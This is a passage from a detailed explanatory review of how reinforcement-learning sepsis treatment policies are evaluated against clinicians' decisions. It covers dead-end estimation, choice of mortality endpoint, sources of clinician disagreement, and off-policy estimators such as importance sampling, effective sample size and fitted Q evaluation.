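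Their method estimates Q_D(s, a), which runs from 0 to –1. Its negative is the lowest possible chance of death after treatment a in state s, assuming the best available care from then on. In a dead-end it is –1 for every treatment. They then limit how often a policy may choose each treatment:

π(a | s) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

If 80% of patients would die after a treatment even with the best later care, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. In a dead-end, where the patient would die whatever the treatment, the limit would be zero for every option, so the rule is useful only for decisions made before that point. A second estimate, of the chance of survival, serves as a check.

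Fatemi and colleagues trained the method on the Boston records and tested it on 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived. Twenty-four hours before death, it flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to patients who died, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. It placed 2.7% of these patients in a dead-end up to 48 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. In the first eight hours of care, 89% of the patients who died had no flag. The estimates typically began to fall four to eight hours before a patient's first flag, while treatments with better estimates were still available.

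If the flags are right, treatment could still have affected the outcome early in most of these stays. That seems to conflict with the reviewers' finding that most sepsis deaths were unpreventable. But a method that relies mainly on vital signs and laboratory results could easily miss a terminal cancer, so the absence of a flag doesn't show that a patient could have been saved.

A red flag also does not prove that death was certain. The team set the threshold for a red flag at –0.25, well short of –1, because that value best separated patients who died from survivors. They warn against treating red flags as exact dead-ends. They also argue that survivors and patients who died were not inherently different, because the two groups had similar scores before the first flag. That comparison covers only 151 patients, and groups with similar average scores can still have different prospects.

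Withdrawal of treatment also affects this method. Fatemi and colleagues counted the last recorded point before an expected death as the death itself, including when doctors disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop treatment. They also gave extra weight in training to the final step of fatal stays, when withdrawal is most likely. Some flagged treatments may therefore result from the decision to let a patient die rather than cause the death.

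*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) tested a later version of the method on 6,188 patients. This version is based on the worst plausible outcomes of each treatment instead of the average. It raised warnings about 10 hours earlier on average than the original. It also better separated patients who died from survivors, with an area under the curve of 0.79 compared with 0.66 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Most of that gain did not depend on using worst outcomes, since adding a penalty for overoptimistic estimates to the original method raised its area under the curve to 0.77. Killian and colleagues make no causal claims about the effects of treatments, so the method is better seen as an early warning system than as a test of which deaths were avoidable.

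### Which deaths to count

The simplest way to deal with comfort care is to exclude everyone who received it. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) excluded all admissions in which doctors withdrew treatment. But this can remove deaths that better treatment would have prevented. Rhee and colleagues describe three deaths that were definitely or probably preventable, and all three patients had received poor care before the decision to move them to comfort care.

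A better approach is to record when doctors limited treatment and stop counting agreement from that point. Earlier decisions stay in the analysis, with the death as their outcome. Researchers can safely exclude patients who, at the start, already had limits on their treatment or whom doctors expected to die very soon. For example, *A Comprehensive Framework for the Evaluation of Individual Treatment Rules* (2022) excluded patients expected to die within three days.

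Labels of this kind usually have to come from clinical notes. In *Classification of Documented Goals of Care Among Hospitalized Patients*, two doctors searched the notes of 109 patients at high risk of death. They found discussions of goals of care for 85, and agreed on how to classify the goals 75% of the time. Researchers should therefore report their results with and without the uncertain cases.

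The choice of endpoint also changes who counts as a survivor.

| What happened to the patient | Death in intensive care? | Death in hospital? | Death within 90 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died on a ward a week after leaving intensive care | No | Yes | Yes |
| Left for a hospice and died three weeks later | No | No | Yes |
| Went home and died of cancer after two months | No | No | Yes |

Deaths in intensive care are closest to the decisions under study, but if only those are counted, patients who leave and die elsewhere are recorded as survivors. Of 967 patients with limited treatment in *End-of-life practices in 11 German intensive care units*, 751 died in intensive care and 816 died in hospital, so 65 would be misclassified this way. Raghu and colleagues (2017) used hospital deaths, which include such patients but miss those discharged to die in a hospice. Rhee and colleagues counted discharge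 to a hospice as a death, and it accounted for 57 of their 300 cases. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) excluded patients who left intensive care and later died in the hospital, which makes survival look better than it was.

A 90-day endpoint, like the AI Clinician's, includes all these patients but also counts deaths that sepsis treatment could not have prevented. *Sepsis-related deaths in the at-risk population on the wards* examined 166 deaths within 90 days of sepsis. Of these, 12 were directly related to the sepsis, 28 were possibly related, and 96 were unrelated. The share of related deaths may be higher in intensive care, where patients are sicker.

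A late endpoint can also distort what a policy learns. The AI Clinician's records stop after about three days, and its developers attached the 90-day outcome to the last recorded step. Ji and colleagues found that the model therefore counted many patients as having left intensive care at that point, even if they were still critically ill. Among simulated patients who survived, 53% were still on vasopressors at the end of their stay, compared with 5% of real ones. The four-hour steps may have contributed, because a patient who needed the drug only at the start of a step counts as being on it throughout.

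Using organ function as the outcome instead of death doesn't avoid the problem, because patients who die have no later score. If a treatment keeps ten very sick patients alive, the average SOFA score among survivors may get worse even though the treatment worked. Huang and Jiang therefore compare organ function only among patients who would survive under either treatment ("always-survivors"). Since nobody can identify all of these patients, they calculate a range. They also require that a new policy not reduce survival. For 1,335 of 1,429 patients with sepsis and SOFA scores above 10, their cautious method left clinicians' use of ventilation unchanged.

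## How good a benchmark are clinicians' own decisions?

Comparing a policy with clinicians' decisions makes those decisions the standard, although nobody knows how many of them were right. Apart from mistakes by the policy, a disagreement can have four causes, and only two of them count against the clinician. Suppose the policy recommends a litre of fluid for the woman with pneumonia, and her doctor gives none.

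| Cause | What happened | Does it count against the doctor? |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The doctor overlooked a rising lactate, and fluid would have helped | Yes |
| Inconsistency | The doctor gave fluid to an identical patient yesterday, and one of the two decisions was worse | Yes |
| Several acceptable treatments | She would do equally well with or without the fluid | No |
| Unrecorded knowledge | The doctor heard crackles in her lungs, a sign of excess fluid that is missing from the data | No |

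All four look the same in the data, where the patient received no fluid although the policy recommended a litre. Inconsistency and acceptable alternatives are especially hard to tell apart because both appear as variation between doctors. The variation is harmless if the treatments are acceptable alternatives that lead to the same results, but if the results differ, some patients get worse care than others for no medical reason.

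Whether following the policy would help depends on why it and clinicians disagree. Suppose they disagree about 100 patients. In 30 cases, the clinician made an error or was inconsistent, and the policy's choice is better. In 50, the two treatments are equally good, and in 20, the clinician knew of a reason the policy's choice was worse. Following the policy would then help 30 patients and harm 20. If those two numbers were swapped, it would help 20 and harm 30, even though the rate of agreement would be the same.

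### Finding errors when some outcomes are missing

Records rarely show what would have happened if a doctor had decided differently, but two economic studies found ways around this problem for diagnosis.

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) studied 246,265 visits to the emergency department of a large US hospital, where doctors decided which patients to test for a blocked heart artery. The tests are expensive and one is invasive, but a missed blockage can kill. An algorithm predicted each patient's risk from 16,405 characteristics available at the start of the visit.

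Test results exist only for patients who were tested, and doctors may have had good reasons for not testing the rest. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore used the algorithm only to pick out groups in which errors were likely, then judged each group by its patients' outcomes rather than treating a mismatch between the doctor and the algorithm as an error. For tested patients, they counted how often the test led to a stent or heart surgery. For untested patients, they counted deaths and serious heart problems over the next 30 days, which should be rare if the doctors were right not to test.

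They found that doctors tested too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones. By their estimate, 62% of tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved, because the patients were predictably unlikely to have a blockage. Yet doctors tested only 38% of the patients in the highest-risk group. Among untested patients in the two highest-risk groups, 8.3% died or had a serious heart problem within 30 days, about four times the 2% at which clinical guidelines recommend considering a test.

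The algorithm also made mistakes. Taken at face value, its predictions implied that tests would find 2,738 blockages among the high-risk patients whom doctors had left untested, ten times as many as doctors had found by testing. But the algorithm's data didn't include electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity that the doctors had seen. The researchers could add ECGs for some patients, and doing so lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of them, including all of the highest-risk untested ones, so the doctors evidently did have relevant information that the algorithm lacked.

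That knowledge does not explain all the untested cases. Doctors order an ECG at the slightest suspicion of heart trouble, so they probably never suspected it in patients who didn't get one. Yet among high-risk untested patients with no ECG, 4.3% died or had a serious heart problem.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer also compared shifts, because patients do not choose their triage team and some teams' patients got more tests than other teams' patients. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts with the most testing were about a third less likely to die within a year than those who arrived during the shifts with the least. Across all patients, the difference was not significant. Patients' recorded characteristics were mostly similar across shifts, but the comparison still assumes that the shifts did not differ in other ways that affect survival.

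The doctors' errors were systematic. A model with 49 variables best predicted whom doctors would test, while the best model of actual risk needed 224. Doctors were fairly good at weighting the factors they used, but they gave too much weight to obvious ones such as chest pain and neglected many small ones. An algorithm can help with errors like these because the neglected information is in the records.

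Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, had the opposite gap in their data. They studied how radiologists diagnose pneumonia, using 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration. Once a patient takes antibiotics, it is often impossible to tell whether they had pneumonia, so unnecessary diagnoses stay hidden. Missed cases become apparent because the patients get worse. The team counted a case as missed if a patient went home undiagnosed and came back with pneumonia within ten days.

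X-rays go more or less at random to whichever radiologist is available, so radiologists working at the same place and time see similar patients. Researchers can therefore rank some of them without knowing which diagnoses were correct. Suppose two radiologists each see 1,000 such patients. The first diagnoses pneumonia in 90 and misses 5 cases, while the second diagnoses it in 120 and misses 15. Since about the same number in each group have pneumonia, the second radiologist caught about 10 fewer cases. The second also made 30 more diagnoses, so about 40 more of them were wrong. The second radiologist is therefore worse at both finding pneumonia and ruling it out, however common it is.

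Radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases. If they differed only in how cautious they were, those who diagnosed more would have missed fewer. A patient's chance of a diagnosis was 8.9% with a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates and 12.3% with one at the 90th. Miss rates ranged from 0.2% at the 10th percentile to 1.8% at the 90th. Chan and colleagues estimated that skill explained 39% of the variation in diagnoses and 78% of the variation in missed cases. These two estimates depend on a model of how radiologists decide, but the ranking of pairs does not.

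Variation between doctors therefore doesn't always mean that those at the extremes should move toward the middle. In the model, radiologists appear to consider a missed case nearly seven times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. A less skilled radiologist, who is less sure who is ill, may then be right to diagnose more people. In SIEPR's *Missed diagnoses*, a Stanford research institute's account of the study, the researchers warn that standardising care could be counterproductive for this reason; better training would help more.

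Neither study measures how often clinicians choose the wrong dose for sepsis. Both rely on undetected illness usually becoming obvious later, but a poor dose of vasopressor does not become obvious in this way.

### Inconsistency or equally good choices?

Clinicians can disagree even when they have the same information. Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, used ratings from 11 intensive care consultants at a Glasgow hospital, who had each scored the severity of the same 60 cases on a five-point scale, using the same six measurements. The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings and applied all 11 models to 2,600 cases from another database. Agreement between the models was low, with an average pairwise kappa of 0.255.

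Unrecorded knowledge can't explain this disagreement, because the consultants saw only the six measurements. However, some of it comes from training the models on only 60 cases. The models did not reproduce their own consultants' ratings well, scoring between 0.50 and 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect. So the consultants themselves probably disagree less than the kappa of 0.255 suggests.

The team also looked for a better standard, with limited success. No consultant stood out as a "super expert" whose ratings could settle the disagreements, and models built from the majority view were consistently weaker than the best available. Combining only the ratings that a model could learn reliably worked better in most cases. An estimated clinician policy also blends many clinicians' decisions and may be no better than the best of them, so comparisons with it call for caution.

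Ratings of severity have no direct effect on patients, but treatments do. If several treatments lead to nearly the same outcome, a policy that recommends only one of them will disagree with many sound decisions. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, proposed a policy that recommends a set of near-equivalent treatments and leaves the choice to the clinician, who can take side effects or the patient's wishes into account. The set for state s is

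π(s) = {a : Q(s, a) ≥ (1 – ζ) × V*(s)}

V* is the value of the best policy from that state, and ζ is the fraction of that value the team is willing to give up. Q is the value of treatment a, assuming the clinician will later always pick the worst treatment in each recommended set. This cautious assumption prevents small losses at each step from adding up to a large one.

Suppose ζ is 0.05 and the best treatment has a value of 80, on a scale from –100 (death) to +100 (survival). The set then includes every treatment with a value of at least 76. If four fluid doses have values of 80, 78, 77 and 60, the policy recommends the first three. A clinician who gives the dose valued at 77 agrees with this policy, but would disagree with one that recommended only the best dose.

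Tang and colleagues trained and tested their policy on the records of 20,940 sepsis patients. With ζ at 0.05, half of the 750 states had more than one recommended treatment, often with similar amounts of fluid. In those states, comparing clinicians' decisions with a policy that recommends only one treatment would overstate how much they meaningfully differ.

"Near-equivalent" treatments can still differ in survival. Ignoring the discount for later rewards, a value of 80 corresponds to 90% survival and a value of 76 to 88%, so the margin allows up to one extra death for every 50 patients. The values also come from old records, so confounding can make two treatments look equivalent when they aren't.

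In one result, the highest doses of both drugs often appeared in the same set as no treatment. The team, which included a critical care physician, suggested that some patients may be so ill that the highest doses and no treatment lead to similar outcomes. But the same result could arise if the few untreated patients in those states were healthier than the rest. In that case, a comparison that counted both choices as agreement would hide one of the most dangerous ways a policy can disagree with clinicians.

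Sicker states had fewer near-equivalent treatments than healthier ones. Tang and colleagues thought this was because the choice of treatment matters less when a patient is stable. But some of the pattern would appear even if the choice mattered equally in both, because the definition allows a 5% loss, which is 4 points in a state valued at 80 but only 1 point in a sicker state valued at 20. The team deliberately made the rule stricter in sicker states, because a loss that is acceptable for a healthy patient could be devastating for a sick one.

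If many doses are nearly equivalent, knowing which one a patient received should add little to a forecast of what happens next. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, tested this with hourly records of 33,779 patients. They trained neural networks to predict how SOFA and two other measures of severity would change over the next 6, 12 and 18 hours. Some networks received the doses of fluid and vasopressor that clinicians gave over that period, while others received the same average dose for every patient, which contains no information about the individual.

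The doses barely improved the predictions. In a further check, the team replaced the real doses in the networks' inputs with other patients' doses or with zeros. The size of the errors varied by less than 0.1 standard deviations for SOFA and less than 0.05 for the other two measures.

One possible reason is that clinicians treat similar patients so consistently that the patient's condition already predicts the dose. To test this, Park and colleagues trained other networks to predict the doses. The networks' predictions were poor, especially for fluids and for doses several hours ahead. So clinicians' treatment did vary, but the variation had little visible relation to patients' outcomes.

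Near-equivalence would explain this, but Park and colleagues suggest other possible reasons. Unrecorded differences between patients may matter more than the doses, filling in missing data may have made patients look more alike, or their networks may not have learned to use the doses. The SOFA result gives some support to the last explanation, because the score rises with the vasopressor dose, so later doses should help predict it even if the drug does nothing for the patient.

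Confounding can also hide a real effect. Suppose two patients have identical records, but a doctor sees that one is getting worse and gives that patient more vasopressor, which restores them to the same condition as the other. Their severity scores end up the same despite different doses, so the dose looks irrelevant even though the drug worked. The study is therefore weak evidence that doses don't matter, but better evidence that these records contain little information for choosing between doses. That is a problem for any claim that a policy would achieve large gains by changing doses.

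### Knowledge that is missing from the record

Researchers can test whether doctors use unrecorded knowledge, at least for diagnosis and triage. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) tested this in an emergency department, where doctors had to decide which patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel to admit to hospital. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard risk score used for this decision, combines nine pieces of recorded information.

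The test compares patients who look alike on paper:

1. Pair each patient with another whose nine inputs are as similar as possible.
2. Measure how well the doctors' decisions match which patients turned out to need hospital care.
3. Swap the two decisions within each pair at random, with a probability of one half, and measure again.
4. Repeat the swapping many times, and count how often the swapped decisions do as well as the real ones.

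If doctors used only the nine inputs, swapping decisions between matching patients would make no difference on average. Suppose doctors admitted one patient and sent the other home in each of 100 matching pairs, and only one patient in each pair needed to be in hospital. Doctors who could not tell the patients apart would admit the right one in about 50 pairs. If they admitted the right one in 70, they almost certainly knew something beyond the nine inputs, because guessing would get at least 70 pairs right less than once in 10,000 tries.

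Alur and colleagues found strong evidence that the doctors used information missing from the score. The score was still arguably more accurate than the doctors overall, which is possible because a doctor can notice something important about a patient yet make poor use of the routine data. A later study, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), also found signs that doctors could distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients among those with bleeding whom an algorithm could not tell apart.

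A sepsis policy uses far more than nine inputs, so a fuller record may include some of what these doctors knew. But even with 16,405 characteristics, the heart attack algorithm did not have the ECG. The test is also hard to apply to sepsis treatment, because it assumes that the doctor's decision does not change the outcome. The decision does not change whether a patient needed hospital care, but survival depends partly on the treatment the doctor chose.

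Experimental evidence from radiology also supports both sides. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave radiologists extra information about the context of each case, AI predictions, or both. The contextual information, which an algorithm may lack, improved their performance on average, but the AI predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew.

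### When both the AI and the physicians struggle

Sepsis experts think advice is most needed in complex cases, where a patient's signs conflict or earlier treatment has failed. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) examined such cases first in old records and then in an experiment with physicians.

Their AI system finds the 100 most similar moments in other patients' records and groups them by the treatment clinicians gave. The 12 possible treatments combine four choices for fluid balance (no fluid, up to a litre, more than a litre, or a diuretic) with three for vasopressors (none, one or several). The system recommends the treatment with the lowest mortality among the similar patients, so confounding can bias its recommendations too.

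The team estimated the value of following this advice for 6,928 patients who were not in the training data, by reweighting the records with weighted importance sampling. Survival scored +15 and death –15, with small rewards and penalties for changes in SOFA. The estimated value of the AI's advice was significantly higher than that of the clinicians' decisions, by 2.97 (95% interval 1.22 to 4.61). The AI and the clinicians agreed on 67.6% of fluid decisions and 90.5% of vasopressor decisions.

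The advantage was absent in most kinds of complex case. Sivaraman and colleagues defined complexity in four ways and, for each definition, compared patients who met it in at least a fifth of their four-hour steps with the remaining patients.

| Definition of a complex case | Patients | AI's value minus clinicians' (95% interval) | Difference in the AI's advantage from other patients (95% interval) |
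|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal results in at least five of eight body systems or test groups | 1,465 | –2.98 (–6.24 to 1.38) | –6.00 (–9.73 to –1.42) |
| Plausible treatments that differ widely | 2,767 | –1.43 (–4.21 to 1.83) | –4.83 (–8.11 to –1.29) |
| At least four plausible treatments | 1,104 | –1.70 (–4.97 to 3.72) | –4.78 (–8.56 to 0.82) |
| SOFA score of 10 or more | 1,819 | 2.37 (–1.28 to 5.37) | –0.14 (–4.26 to 3.19) |

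Only the first two differences in the last column are significant, so the study shows that the AI's advantage was smaller in complex cases under two of the four definitions. It does not show that the AI was worse than clinicians in those cases, because none of the differences in the second-to-last column are significant.

A high SOFA score did not significantly change the AI's advantage. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that complexity itself, and not just severity, may have weakened the advice. That is plausible, since a patient can be gravely ill without being a complex case. But the interval for SOFA is wide and includes a drop of more than 4 points, which would eliminate the AI's advantage. The system also predicted deaths less accurately in patients with high SOFA scores than in any of the other three groups.

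For the experiment, the team recruited US critical care physicians in late 2025 and analysed responses from 228. Each decided on the next four hours of treatment for four to six patients, described in short texts based on complex real cases. One patient was a 71-year-old man with heart failure and an infected gallbladder. He was on two vasopressors, had received three litres of fluid in a day, and needed increasing support from a ventilator. More fluid might have helped his blood pressure but harmed his breathing.

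The physicians had 14 to 16 treatment plans to choose from. Five experienced specialists had already rated every plan from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help), without seeing the AI's advice. A physician's choice counted as optimal if no other plan for that patient had a higher rating.

The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three kinds of advice and withheld the advice for one case to see what physicians would do unaided. They also simulated what would have happened if physicians had always followed the advice.

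| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Unaided physicians chose an optimal plan less than half the time. Together, they picked an average of 7.7 different plans per patient. They had all read the same description, so the variation cannot come from unrecorded knowledge about the patient. It must come from error, inconsistency or a choice between acceptable plans.

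Physicians who saw one recommended treatment made a significantly larger share of optimal choices than those who saw options to avoid. They did not do significantly better than unaided physicians (p = 0.077) or those who saw options to consider (p = 0.14) after correction for multiple comparisons. The originally planned analysis, which used the full range of ratings instead of the share of optimal choices, found only one significant difference, and that one barely reached significance (p = 0.049). The experiment is therefore better evidence about how to present advice than about whether advice helps.

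Physicians who saw a single recommendation also scored 56.3%, far above the 31.8% they would have scored by always following it. They chose the exact plan that the AI recommended 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians. This increase was not significantly larger when the advice was good, so they did not simply ignore poor advice. But when the advice was poor, they often chose a neighboring plan, such as the recommended fluids with a different vasopressor decision. These neighboring plans were much more likely to be optimal than plans further from the advice.

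Sivaraman and colleagues added this analysis after collecting the data, so it needs confirmation. If the result holds up, it is a problem for exact match rates, which treat a physician who improves on a recommendation the same as one who rejects it.

The physicians had two advantages over the AI. The descriptions included physical examinations and scans from the patients' discharge notes, which the AI's data lacked. Physicians could also choose conditional plans, such as giving a little fluid and starting a vasopressor only if the patient did not respond. The AI could not recommend such plans.

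The expert panel's ratings show how a decision compares with the considered judgment of specialists who had the same facts, but not whether the patient would have lived. The panel is itself a clinician benchmark, so if specialists share a mistaken belief about fluids, a physician with the same belief will score well and an AI that has learned to avoid the mistake will score badly.

The panel members' ratings also differed by more than three points for 28 of the 88 plans, and they settled those scores by discussion. Every patient had at least three plans that the panel thought at least somewhat likely to help, so many of the physicians' "suboptimal" choices may have been acceptable. The comparisons between the kinds of advice changed little when the team also accepted plans rated 6 or higher.

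### Why clinicians remain the usual benchmark

Despite these faults, clinicians' decisions can draw on information that a learned policy lacks, because the clinician saw the patient in person. Of the 158 physicians who wrote comments in the experiment, 22 said that details such as bedside assessments would help them decide, and 17 said that the AI would not be useful unless it took in more of this context. The comments were voluntary and can't show how much the missing details would have changed outcomes. But the studies of bleeding and heart attacks give good reason to believe that doctors act on such details and are often right to do so.

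Some of the missing knowledge is about what the patient wants. One of the experiment's cases was a 51-year-old man whose pancreatic cancer had spread. He had refused resuscitation and a ventilator, but otherwise wanted aggressive treatment so that he could go home to his family. A policy that maximises survival cannot account for those wishes unless someone records them and builds them into the reward.

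Clinicians are also accountable for their decisions. A colleague or a relative can ask the woman's doctor why she got no fluid, and the doctor can reconsider within minutes if she gets worse. A policy recommends a dose for the next four hours, usually without a reason that a clinician could check. In the sepsis experiment, 23 physicians asked for an explanation of what caused the AI's advice. Accountability is a reason to leave the final decision with a clinician, though it is not evidence that the decision is correct. Alur and colleagues set accountability aside and still concluded that an algorithm's greater accuracy is not enough to justify replacing doctors, because replacing them may lose what only they know.

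The safety of clinicians' care is also better known, because patients received it and hospitals can count how many survived. Survival under an untried policy has to be estimated, and the estimate depends on all the assumptions discussed earlier. This difference matters most in ordinary cases, where guidelines are well established and thousands of patients have had much the same treatment. A policy that departs from that treatment risks a known good result for an uncertain gain, so the burden of proof is on those proposing the policy, even though ordinary care may not be the best possible.

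Clinicians' decisions are a much weaker benchmark in complex cases. If physicians would choose seven or eight different plans for the same patient, a policy that matches the plan of the doctor on duty still differs from what most of that doctor's colleagues would choose. The same recommendation might have counted as a disagreement if another doctor had been on duty.

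## How can one find out whether a different treatment would have helped?

The most direct way is to choose at random which patients are treated according to the policy. The groups are then alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded, so a difference in survival too large to be luck comes from the difference in treatment. But a hospital needs good reasons to try an unproven sepsis policy on very sick patients, and those reasons have to come mostly from old records.

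*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) sorts the possible evidence into six rungs. Each rung depends on the ones below it and doesn't replace them.

| Rung | Question | Example for a sepsis policy |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the problem match the clinical decision? | Are four-hour steps short enough? |
| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Did clinicians sometimes give similar patients the policy's treatment, and do the records include their reasons? |
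| Estimation | Does the policy seem to improve outcomes? | What mortality do several methods estimate, and with what uncertainty? |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Is there still a gain with another reward or in another hospital? |
| Prospective study | Does the policy help when clinicians use it? | Do more patients survive in a trial? |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Do results hold up as patients and practice change? |

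The earlier sections on steps, confounding and support concern the first two rungs. Most published work stops at the third or fourth. Zhao's review of the literature through 2025 found that studies of old records dominate the field. Zhao considers a good score on old records an early result. Such a score can identify promising policies and rule out poorly supported ones, but it can't show that care would improve.

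### Reweighting a whole stay

The single-decision estimator described earlier can be extended to whole stays. Each patient's weight, wᵢ, is then the product of the ratios q/p used in Tan and colleagues' mortality estimate, with one ratio for every decision:

V = (1/N) × Σ wᵢRᵢ

Here Rᵢ is patient i's total reward. As before, q is the policy's probability of choosing the treatment given, and p is the clinicians'. This method is called sequential importance sampling. If the policy recommends a single treatment with certainty, q is always 1 or 0, so one mismatch reduces the weight of the whole stay to zero. If the woman with pneumonia had 18 decisions and 17 matched the policy, her stay would still get zero weight.

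Few stays match the policy's decisions from beginning to end. If a policy matches clinicians on 90% of decisions and each match is independent of the others, all 13 decisions in a stay match with probability 0.9¹³, or about 25%.

| Match rate per decision | 4-decision stays that match throughout | 13-decision stays that match throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81% | 51% |
| 90% | 66% | 25% |
| 80% | 41% | 5.5% |
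| 70% | 24% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 6% | 0.01% |

Real matches are not independent. A patient who needs no drugs may match a cautious policy for days, so the true shares can be higher than those in the table. But the table still shows why there is less evidence about a policy that differs more from clinicians' decisions. It also shows that the patients who remain are unusual. At a match rate of 70%, a stay with four decisions is about 25 times as likely to match throughout as a stay with 13.

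Gottesman and colleagues found both effects in their sepsis data, where the average stay had 13 decisions. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had a weight above zero under the learned policy, and their stays averaged 3.7 decisions. The researchers then tried a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common treatment for each state, the closest that a policy with one recommendation per state can get to clinicians' decisions. Only 167 patients had a weight above zero, and their stays averaged six decisions. Neither group provides much evidence about what the woman with pneumonia needs on her third day.

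The weights of the remaining patients can be very large. If clinicians choose the policy's treatment half the time at each of 13 decisions, a stay that matches throughout has a weight of 2¹³, or 8,192. In work by Gottesman and colleagues, every real outcome lay between –100 and 100, but the basic estimators produced values that were wrong by many orders of magnitude. Researchers therefore usually divide by the total weight instead of by N. This keeps the estimate within a plausible range but adds some bias, and the estimate still depends on the same few patients.

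### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients that would carry as much information as the reweighted records do:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If 100 patients all have the same weight, it is 100. If 99 have a weight of 1 and the last has a weight of 100, it is 199² / 10,099, or about 3.9. The estimate is then roughly as uncertain as an average over four patients. (Gottesman and colleagues used the term for the number of patients with a weight above zero, which is never smaller than the result of this formula.)

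Pei and colleagues designed their sepsis policy to stay close to clinical practice. A language model trained to imitate clinicians proposes eight treatments, and a separate program trained on outcomes picks one. Even so, the effective sample size for their 500 test patients was 1.9, and one patient accounted for two thirds of the total weight.

A second policy, which only imitated clinicians, had an effective sample size of 2.46, hardly better than the first. Pei and colleagues fitted it to the same records as their estimated clinician policy, using the same kind of network but a different random start and a slightly stronger preference for the most likely treatments. Small differences in the ratio q/p multiply over a stay, so a patient whose ratio is 1.2 at all 13 decisions gets almost 200 times the weight of one whose ratio is always 0.8. A low effective sample size can therefore result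 from how researchers model clinicians, as well as from real differences between the policy and clinical practice.

When Pei and colleagues evaluated the estimated clinician policy against itself, every ratio was 1 and the effective sample size was 500. Both numbers would be the same even if the estimate described clinicians badly.

Making a policy more like clinicians' practice gives it more support in the data, but also makes any difference from clinicians harder to detect. Pei and colleagues' results for 571 patients at a Beijing hospital are consistent with this, although they were testing whether the language model could be reused at a new site. To avoid basing the evaluation on very few patients, they blended each policy with the estimated clinician policy until the effective sample size in validation data was at least 10 at every step. The estimated gain over clinicians was then 0.058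 on a scale from –1 to 1 (interval –0.043 to 0.172), compared with 0.214 in the Boston data. The blending may not explain the whole drop, because the hospitals differ in other ways and the Beijing test covered only vasopressors. But a blended version of a random policy scored exactly the same as clinicians, which suggests that the blended policies had become too similar to tell apart.

Claims of large gains are harder to check. *Deep reinforcement learning extracts the optimal sepsis treatment policy from treatment records* (2024) estimated that its policy would raise survival by up to 10.03%, and found that the policy used vasopressors quite differently from physicians. A policy must differ from physicians' decisions to improve survival by a large amount, but those differences leave fewer records of patients who were treated as the policy recommends.

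### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation avoids discarding stays that match only in part. It estimates Q(s, a), the expected return if a patient in state s gets treatment a now and the policy makes every later decision:

1. Take every recorded decision, with its state s, treatment a, reward r and next state s′.
2. Calculate a target, y = r + γ × Σ q(a′ | s′) × Q(s′, a′), which is the reward received plus the estimated value of continuing under the policy.
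3. Fit a model that predicts y from s and a.
4. Recalculate the targets with the new model, and repeat until the estimates settle.
5. For each patient's first state, calculate the value of the treatments the policy would choose there, and average over all patients.

Suppose the woman's first treatment matched the policy, but at the second decision her doctor withheld a vasopressor that the policy would have given, and she died. Sequential importance sampling would discard her record. Fitted Q evaluation instead uses patients in the same state who did get the drug. If the model estimates that 75% of them would survive under the policy, and survival is worth 1 and death 0, then the target for her first decision is 0.75 (ignoring the discount). Her death lowers only the estimated value of withholding the drug at the second decision.

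The method's weakness is that the 0.75 comes from a model of other patients. If hardly anyone in that state received the drug, the model has to extrapolate from different states. If the patients who received it were healthier in ways the records don't show, the estimate is too high, and the error carries back to the estimates for every earlier decision. The method makes better use of the data than reweighting does, but it does not correct for unrecorded confounding.

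A common compromise is a doubly robust estimate, which starts with the model's prediction and uses reweighted records to correct its errors. Pei and colleagues used this method for their main result, the gain of 0.214 in the Boston data, with an interval from 0.091 to 0.300. That interval is narrow for an effective sample size of 1.9. One reason is that it omits the uncertainty from training the models, as Pei and colleagues acknowledge.

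The doubly robust method and fitted Q evaluation both gave Pei and colleagues' policy a higher value than clinicians' decisions. But their estimates differed widely for a policy that picks treatments at random. Fitted Q evaluation gave it a value of 0.395, which corresponds to about 70% survival. The doubly robust estimate was –1.498, which is impossible because the value could not fall below –1 even if every patient died. Pei and colleagues consider agreement between the methods more informative than either result alone. This is reasonable, but the methods aren't independent, because the doubly robust estimate uses the fitted Q models. Zhao also warns that agreement between estimators does not show that their shared assumptions are correct.

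Other models can greatly overestimate how well a policy would do. Gottesman and colleagues used a model of how patients move between states and got a value of about 70 for their learned policy. With their discount factor of 0.95, saving every patient after a typical stay would be worth only about 50. To reach 70, the policy would have to save every patient and also roughly halve the average stay.

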